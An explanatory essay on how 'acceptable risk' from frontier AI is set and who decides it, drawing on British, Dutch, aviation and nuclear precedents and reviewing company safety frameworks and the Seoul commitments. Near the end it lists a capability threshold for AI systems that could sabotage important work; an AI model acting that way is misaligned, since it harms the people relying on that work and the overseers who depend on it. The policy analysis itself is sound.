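# Acceptable AI risk and who decides it: inclusive rulemaking and underrepresented countries in international AI governance

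## What does "acceptable risk" from AI mean, and why is it an international question?

Acceptable risk is a level of risk that those entitled to decide agree to bear, given the benefits of an activity and the cost of making it safer. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have used the idea for decades, but it is newer and much less settled in artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, decide whether to build and release the most powerful AI models, and the results affect people in nearly every country. States have begun to write joint rules for these models. Any such rule allows some risk, so the states have to decide how much to allow and which of them take part in that decision.

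Suppose a US company has built a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Programmers could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break in. The company estimates that a typical country now faces a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that cuts off its electricity for days, and that releasing the model would raise the chance to 2.1%. (These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones so precisely.) If the company releases the model, it accepts an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, mostly on behalf of people in other countries whom nobody asked. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that every decision to deploy such a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes the level down.

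A similar case arose in early April 2026, when the US company Anthropic decided against publicly releasing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests showing that the model could find and exploit software flaws at a level the company thought too risky. About 50 organisations got access for defensive work. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It had worked out the expansion with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and only one government, that of the United States.

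In mid-June, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had effectively barred everyone except US nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*.

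Even the cautious choice of withholding a model puts people at risk, though partly different people than releasing it would. A commentary in Just Security observed that defenders can use this kind of model to patch software almost as readily as attackers can use it for hacking. A power company without access is left with flaws that an attacker with another model may find.

### Risk, and how much of it to accept

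General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. A chess program is not general-purpose AI because it does only one thing. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change from year to year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and safety engineers use much the same definition. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, but this loses information. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of 10 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, yet few people would consider them equivalent. Partly for this reason, many regulators set separate limits on the risk of one person dying and the risk of a single event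 killing many.

Almost no complex technology is free of risk. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, therefore defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and adds that one has to ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. Many industries sort the possible answers into bands:

- Unacceptable risk is so high that the activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits.
- Tolerable risk is risk that people put up with on the condition that the operator keeps reducing it. The usual test, which goes back to a British law of 1974, is that the operator must add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
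- Broadly acceptable risk is low enough that nobody has to do anything further.

Regulators in some industries attach numbers to these bands. If 0.1 percentage points falls in the middle, "tolerable" band, the company with the flaw-finding model must decide whether the cost of a further safeguard, such as another month of testing or an identity check on users, is "grossly disproportionate" to the protection it gives. Critics have long complained that this test is vague. AI adds another difficulty because the company pays for the safeguard while most of the protection goes to strangers, which gives the company a reason to find the cost excessive.

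### Four kinds of limit

A rule needs something that people can check. Writers on AI discuss four kinds of limit and do not always distinguish them. OpenAI, for example, has called limits on capability "risk thresholds."

| Kind of limit | What it limits | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of a harm | A release must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. |
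| Capability threshold | What a model can do before its developer must add set safeguards | Once a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, its developer must restrict it to vetted users. |
| Red line | A capability or use that no safeguard can make permissible | No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon on its own authority. |
| Training-compute threshold | The amount of calculation that goes into training a model | The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. |

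Only the first of these is a measure of risk. Training compute is easy to calculate, even before training starts, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. But it indicates a model's capabilities only roughly, and the resulting harm even less precisely, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability is a better guide to harm, and developers can test for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable.

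Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can be used together. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers test for. Koessler and colleagues recommended this approach because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. They also wanted other considerations, such as expert judgment, to help set the capability threshold.

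The harm a model does depends not only on its capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. The same capability threshold can therefore correspond to a modest risk in one country and a severe risk in another. A threshold also does not determine who gets access to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks and compute thresholds both set duties for developers as capability rises, but give little guidance on who downstream may obtain that capability.

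*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. People who propose a red line usually refuse to weigh the harm against any benefit. That makes the rule simpler to express, but countries must still agree on what to prohibit and how to tell when someone has crossed the line.

### What experts can settle

The size of the risk is a factual question, but it is hard to answer for frontier AI because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why these systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. Better research would still narrow the range of answers.

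Research also helps answer how much risk is too much, for whom, and in return for what. Experts can work out what a safeguard would cost and report what risks people already run in ordinary life, for example by driving. They can also catch inconsistency. For example, a government that tolerates ten times as many expected deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks as from AI-assisted biological attacks ought to have a reason, but it may not have noticed the difference.

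Koessler and colleagues describe the trade-offs that remain after all that work: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the expense of a safeguard justifies going without it, and whether it is worse to block a harmless model or release a dangerous one when the evidence is unclear. Imagine two specialists who agree on every number in the power-grid example. One thinks faster medical research is worth 0.1 percentage points of risk. The other replies that the patients who would benefit first and the people who would lose their electricity live in different countries. Neither has made a technical mistake, and knowing more about software would not settle their disagreement.

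A numerical risk threshold can also conceal value judgments, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation, most of whose members are rich countries). The document summarises a session at which people from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries and the EU's AI Office acknowledged that any threshold involves such judgments.

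The choice of baseline is one example. Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen starting point such as the models already on the market. Suppose the yearly chance of a blackout starts at 2%, and each release may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models. If ten companies release models in turn and each adds the maximum, the chance rises to 3% without anyone breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, and that this could let the total risk climb unnoticed. A fixed baseline would prevent this but might penalise a company for risk that others had already created, so whoever chooses the baseline also decides who carries the accumulated risk.

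Habli wants affected people to have a real part in the decision, but allows that trusted representatives, such as regulators, can speak for them, so the public does not have to vote on every release. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Relying on regulators is reasonable within one country, but a regulator answers to the public of its own country.

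### Why a national limit may not be enough

A nuclear regulator can count the people who live within a given distance of a power plant. Frontier AI companies sell their services worldwide, and an attacker can reach any computer on the internet, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk estimates for frontier AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world.

In the power-grid example, a regulator that counts only its own country would expect 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one every thousand years. If 50 countries face the same increase, the world can expect 0.05 extra attacks a year, or one every twenty years. The regulator could decide in good faith that the national figure is broadly acceptable without considering the global one.

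A strict limit in one state that hosts frontier developers can still protect people far beyond its borders, including people whose own governments have no AI policy, because so few states host these developers. But that protection lasts only as long as the state keeps the limit, and the limit does not bind developers elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, caution in one state would mostly delay the risk. States have not agreed on a common limit either. As of January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

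Countries also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Many banks run on decades-old software connected to newer systems, and FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) places the weak points where the two connect. Repairing them takes skilled people and, increasingly, access to the best models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that most of the world lacked that access and warned that governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for their security, though it added that experts were split on the scale of the threat. Many states cannot realistically build their own alternative. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. That figure doesn't directly measure cyber defence, but a country without computing power cannot build its own models.

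The benefits are uneven as well. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries that use little AI can still be harmed by it, since criminals can use it to attack a hospital where nobody has ever used a chatbot. These countries might therefore want stricter limits, or they might want looser ones if strict limits would keep useful models out of their reach. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Nobody can deduce such preferences from adoption statistics, which is a practical reason to ask countries what they want.

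### Taking part and changing the result

Asking countries for their views can mean very little, though. Participation means taking part in making a rule, for instance by attending the meetings or commenting on a draft, while influence means changing what the rule says. A country can easily have one without the other, and counting the countries in a room measures only participation.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows the gap, although it is a scientific assessment and makes no rules. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers kept full discretion over the text. There is a good case for this arrangement, since readers would trust the findings less if governments could edit them. But the membership list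 does not show whether the Kenyan nominee's comments changed a single sentence. Showing that would require finding a point that was missing from the draft, that the nominee raised, that appears in the final text, and that the writers would probably not have added otherwise.

A large state can also influence a rule without participating, because drafters may soften a clause if they expect that state to object. Underrepresented countries, those with little or no part in the bodies that write international AI rules, can seldom count on this. Their influence therefore depends heavily on whether the procedure is inclusive, meaning that those affected can propose, object and get an answer. Good methods for this are scarce even inside companies. Ziosi and colleagues list turning consultation with affected people into concrete decisions about risk as an unsolved problem for organisations.

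## How have other fields decided how safe is safe enough?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring what risks people accept from their behaviour instead of asking them. Starr reasoned that if a society has put up with a certain number of deaths from cars or coal mines for decades, that number is roughly what it will tolerate in return for the benefits. Starr took US accident statistics, estimated the risk and the benefit of each activity, and plotted one against the other. The public appeared to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than risks it had not chosen. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

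Other writers began to quote these results as laws of human behaviour, often without Starr's own caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data and got different results. Risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only three usable points, because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural disasters. The two curves crossed, so the 1,000-fold gap depended on where one measured it. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method.

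Better data would not completely fix the method, because putting up with a risk is different from agreeing to it. A miner may take a dangerous job because it is the only job in town. People in poor countries live with many risks they cannot afford to reduce, and a regulator who inferred their preferences from accident statistics would conclude that they want less protection than anyone else.

### Asking people directly

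In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to judge how safe each should be. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people have come to accept current levels of risk. But Starr was partly right about benefits, because the participants' own acceptable levels allowed more risk where they saw more benefit.

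Whether a risk was voluntary only partly explained how people judged it. Fischhoff and colleagues asked about nine characteristics of each risk, and in later surveys they grouped such characteristics under two headings, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and beyond people's control, and unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both. The League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed the death statistics more closely, ranked it twentieth.

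People may reasonably think it worse to lose a whole town at once than to lose the same number of people in scattered car crashes, and worse to die from someone else's decision than from their own, so that gap is not necessarily a mistake by the public. Surveys are good at bringing out such concerns but much less good at producing a number, because, as *Risk within reason* notes, people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold at all. The views of 76 members of one American organisation also cannot represent those of the whole world.

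In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of deciding what risk is acceptable. Formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis, makes assumptions explicit but still depends on the analyst's value judgments. Precedent, which includes Starr's method, repeats a society's past mistakes and offers little help with a new technology. Professional judgment draws on practical experience, but engineers have no special authority to decide what risks the public should bear, and their clients may prefer a cheap answer. The book concluded that none of the three is enough alone. It also argued that people accept options rather than risks. For example, a family accepts the danger of a gas heater because the alternative is a cold house, but might reject it if a safer heater cost the same.

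### The British framework

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, mixed all three methods. Its framework, which it first developed for nuclear power stations in the 1980s, uses the unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable bands described earlier. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives the boundaries as a yearly chance of death for one person:

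- For workers, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
- For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000.
- For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Between the upper and lower boundaries, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limits protect individuals from being exposed to high risks for the benefit of others. A power station may not expose its neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of death just because millions of people would get cheaper electricity. Below the upper limits, costs and benefits carry more weight. Operators should follow good industry practice throughout.

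HSE justified the lower boundary by comparing it with people's ordinary risk of death. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra risk of 1 in a million increases it by one part in 10,000. The upper limits have a weaker justification and, by HSE's account, "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

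Public concern often mattered more than the measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies running adventure activities, even though such deaths had been rare. The average risk to the public from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is broadly acceptable, but HSE kept taking action because some landlords skipped safety checks and endangered their tenants, many of them young. A worldwide average for AI risk could hide the same kind of unfairness if a few countries bore most of the harm.

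In 2024 HSE still presented the 2001 document as an account of how it makes decisions, but people still argue over what its terms mean. After nearly forty years with the same framework, the government and its regulators still disagree about how much safety it requires. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers complained that the nuclear industry had become too cautious. They objected to a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of dose), when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. They promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" and a panel to define the framework's terms for nuclear power, but left the framework itself and the legal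 dose limits unchanged.

### Aircraft and reactors

US aviation uses a much smaller number. In a 1988 document cited by Koessler and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration said that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each type of failure, not to the overall crash rate.

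European aviation guidance explains the arithmetic behind the "one in a billion" figure. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight-hours.

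Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers measure how often the parts fail and use those rates to calculate the chance that the whole system fails. If a plane has three hydraulic systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This calculation can greatly underestimate the risk if a single fault could disable all three.

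In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors based on the risks people already faced. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals were policy aims and did not become conditions of a reactor's licence.

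Engineers also need targets they can calculate for a particular reactor. Behrens and Özcan report US figures in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radiation. The core-damage figure they give for France is ten times stricter.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Regulators use a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve, to set a separate limit for accidents with many deaths. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a site whose curve rises above the line has too much risk.

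HSE based its limit on an earlier decision about the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the risk to the surrounding population, and ministers had decided that it was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen at a given site more than once in 5,000 years.

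The Netherlands has used a guide value that its environment ministry set out in 1993. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024), a provincial guide for local officials, gives the yearly chance for fixed sites as 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. All three points fit the formula 0.001/N², where N is the number of deaths. For 50 deaths, the formula gives 1 in 2.5 million. The British figure is 1 in 5,000, so the Dutch one is 500 times stricter.

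The gap also depends on the size of the accident. HSE published only the 50-death figure. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended that figure to accidents of other sizes by assuming that accidents with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer. The Dutch formula requires them to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | British line (yearly chance) | Dutch guide value (yearly chance) | How much stricter the Dutch value is |
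|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 times |

The British line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year at every point in the table. The Dutch line allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year at 10 deaths but only 0.000001 at 1,000, so it gives large disasters more weight than their death tolls alone would. The Dutch guide's stated reason is to prevent social disruption, which is a value judgment.

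The British and Dutch figures both count accidents with at least N deaths, per year and per industrial site, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* plots them on a single chart. But comparing them directly may not be fair, because exceeding them has different consequences. Risk above the British figure is intolerable, and operators must still look for reasonable improvements below it. The Dutch figure is a reference, not a legal limit. Officials may approve a project that exceeds it, but they have to consider other locations and safer designs, and explain what risk remains. A fairer British counterpart may be the boundary below which risk is broadly acceptable, which the inspectors' guidance put 100 times lower, at 1 in 500,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. The Dutch figure is only five times stricter than that.

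Neither Britain nor the Netherlands applied its number mechanically. Under that guidance, British policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk that exceeded only the limit for multiple deaths. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a new Dutch planning law replaces the national test of group risk with zones for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, although the province still uses the old value as a reference. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared the two systems and found that they led to very similar land use and levels of risk.

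Two rich, neighbouring democracies with similar industries wrote down limits that differ 500-fold, yet people living near their chemical plants may have noticed little difference. States negotiating a shared limit for AI would have to agree on what follows from exceeding it as well as on the number. They should also expect to start far apart because, as HSE remarks, "what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another".

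### Putting a price on safety

To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, analysts have to compare money with lives, usually by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is £1 million. HSE used about that figure in 2001, taking it from the appraisal of road schemes. It explained that the figure was not what a court or society would consider a real person's life to be worth, and it favoured higher values for risks that people particularly dislike.

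By 2008 the inspectors' guidance had raised the value of preventing one death to £1.65 million. At that figure, a new valve that would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths at a chemical plant over its lifetime has a safety benefit of £165,000. Under the "grossly disproportionate" test, the plant may have to pay more than this. The guidance multiplied the benefit by a factor ranging from 1, for risks near the bottom of the tolerable band, to perhaps 10, for those near the top. The plant might therefore have to spend anything from £165,000 to £1.65 million. According to the guidance, it was unclear how the factor should rise in between.

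The bigger problem for an international rule is that the value of a statistical life rises with income, because people can only pay with money they have. Suppose a safeguard on an AI model costs $20 million and would prevent ten deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals. In a country that values a statistical life at $5 million, the benefit is $50 million and the safeguard passes. In a poorer country that uses $200,000, the benefit is $2 million and the safeguard fails, although it would save just as many people.

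There is a reasonable argument for using lower values in poor countries when the country at risk pays for the safeguard. A government with a small budget that spent $5 million to prevent each industrial death would have less left for vaccines, which can save a life much more cheaply. But if a US company pays and the deaths would occur in Malawi, the money saved by omitting the safeguard does not go to Malawian clinics. The argument still has some force if the company would pass the cost on to Malawian users or stop serving them.

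A single worldwide value of life would treat every death alike, but states would have to choose it. A value from the rich countries would justify costly safeguards and might keep some useful models off the market, while a world average would give rich countries less protection than they demand at home. Governments disagreed over the same calculation in a 1995 climate assessment. Some may reject the calculation altogether. The dissertation *How safe is safe enough?* cautions that its cost-benefit conclusions depend on an ethic that considers only outcomes, and that other approaches might give very different results.

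### What does not carry over to AI

Aviation regulators had an accident rate to divide up, but frontier AI has none for the worst harms, and a period without disasters is weak evidence of safety. It takes about 3,000 years without an event to be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below 1 in 1,000. In the earlier power-grid example, 50 countries would together expect 1.05 attacks a year instead of 1, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance within a politician's career.

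Other industries often began setting safety rules after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. A comparable AI disaster would give regulators data, but waiting for one would mean accepting serious harm.

Reactor engineers have few accidents to learn from, so they model how a plant could fail, down to individual valves. AI researchers have no agreed model of this kind, and Ziosi and colleagues see no stable scientific consensus on which to build one. Redundancy, as in the three hydraulic systems, is also hard to reproduce in AI. If a developer uses three copies of a model to check one another's work, they may all miss the same error because they learned from the same data. AI safeguards also have to stop criminals, who, unlike rusting pipes, change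 their approach when an attempt fails.

A numerical risk limit is easier to abuse when the models used to estimate risk are weak. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Nuclear and aviation companies have the same incentive, but Behrens and Özcan found that regulators in those industries set the acceptable level, make companies prove that they meet it and send inspectors to check. In AI, they found mainly voluntary commitments by developers.

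Regulators cannot simply extend the F-N curves to AI catastrophes, either. For an accident that kills a million people, the British line would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, and the Dutch formula 1 in a quadrillion. These differ by a factor of 10 million, and no evidence could show which is right. HSE intended its limit for large industrial sites and doubted whether it was valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

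The regulation of workplace chemicals is a more useful precedent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive often lacked the data to estimate how likely a substance was to make workers ill, so it limited the concentration in the air instead. One committee reviewed the science, and where it could find no reliably safe level, a second committee weighed health against cost. Both committees included representatives of employers and employees. Capability thresholds for AI similarly substitute for a limit on risk.

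But tests of an AI model, unlike tests of a chemical whose toxicity doesn't change, can be out of date within months because users have connected the model to new tools or found better ways of prompting it. The people who set the limit would have to keep revisiting it. HSE recommends this for ordinary industrial risks too, but few regulators have ever had to do it so often.

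## What limits on risk from general-purpose AI exist, and who set them?

British and Dutch regulators have set a maximum acceptable frequency for fatal industrial accidents. No government has set a comparable limit for general-purpose AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared the rules of the European Union, China and the United States and found that none includes a number for acceptable risk or a technical way to check that a system meets one. Existing limits are mostly capability thresholds, and frontier AI companies wrote most of them.

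### From a risk threshold to a working rule

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold and decide how good the safeguards must be once a model crosses that capability threshold.

Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that closes a large hospital for a week, and a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most 0.1 such attacks a year worldwide, or one every ten years. Analysts estimate the following (all the numbers are invented):

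- Each year, 200 criminal groups would try to use the model for such an attack.
- The developer's safeguards fail to stop a share of these groups, *s*.
- Of the groups that get the model's help, a share, *c*, break into a hospital network that would otherwise have kept them out.
- One break-in in 20 closes the hospital for a week. In the other cases, staff notice in time.

The model then adds 200 × *s* × *c* × 1/20 = 10 × *s* × *c* attacks a year. This stays within the limit of 0.1 only if *s* × *c* is at most 0.01.

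Without any safeguards, *s* is 1, so *c* can be at most 1%, which is the capability threshold. The developer can test for it by asking volunteers to break into a practice network, half of them with the model's help and half without, and comparing how often they succeed. If the next model raises *c* to 20%, the developer may release it only when *s* is 5% or less, which means the safeguards must stop at least 95% of the groups.

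The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If the attackers mostly choose hospitals that are slow to notice intruders, and one in five break-ins closes a hospital, the capability threshold falls from 1% to 0.25%. A company that wanted a lower risk estimate could halve three of the inputs, perhaps while keeping each within the range of reasonable opinion, and cut the estimate to an eighth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use outside assessors, or to have different assessors estimate different steps.

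Someone also has to decide which harms to count together. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the three old limits. Someone must also choose the time period, since a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover an attack that takes years to prepare.

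In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly set their capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if few criminals would get access to the model. It also means nobody can tell how much risk the threshold allows.

### The Seoul promises

In a Ministerial Statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 states and the EU said they intended to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile signed it, but China did not.

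Alongside it, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The companies agreed to seek input on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. For most of the leading developers, the home government is that of the United States. Kenya's government signed a statement about identifying thresholds, but no company had promised to ask Kenya where to set company thresholds.

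The states have not produced any shared thresholds, including at their next summit, in Paris in February 2025. However, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve of the companies have published frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Six others that promised to publish one have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never made that promise.

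Most of the twelve can say they met the literal terms of the promise, because it allowed thresholds based on capability. But they also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, and their frameworks do this much less well.

### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework that never mentioned a practice got 0% for it, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two other researchers reviewed all 780 scores.

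Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Several companies described outcomes they wanted to prevent, but none gave both a severity and a probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, without saying what chance of this it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe".

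Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned relevant research and information from industry forums. Stelling and colleagues therefore found no evidence that any of the twelve companies had asked the public how much risk is acceptable. However, they graded only the companies' frameworks, not their other documents or internal practices, so some companies may have asked without recording it in their frameworks.

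The overall ranking deserves some caution. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind and Meta almost equally, at 20% and 21%, but another group of graders, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high.

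Companies can also remove thresholds they have published. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, omitted those thresholds.

### Anthropic's framework today

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework in less than three years. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It gave the sensible reason that rushing makes tests worse, but a nuclear operator that missed an inspection date could not change the date in response.

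The version that Stelling and colleagues graded is no longer in force. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. It sets capability thresholds for four dangers:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-funded teams in developing new ones
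- AI systems that could sabotage important work
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all research on AI itself

One test for the last of these is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

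For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision.

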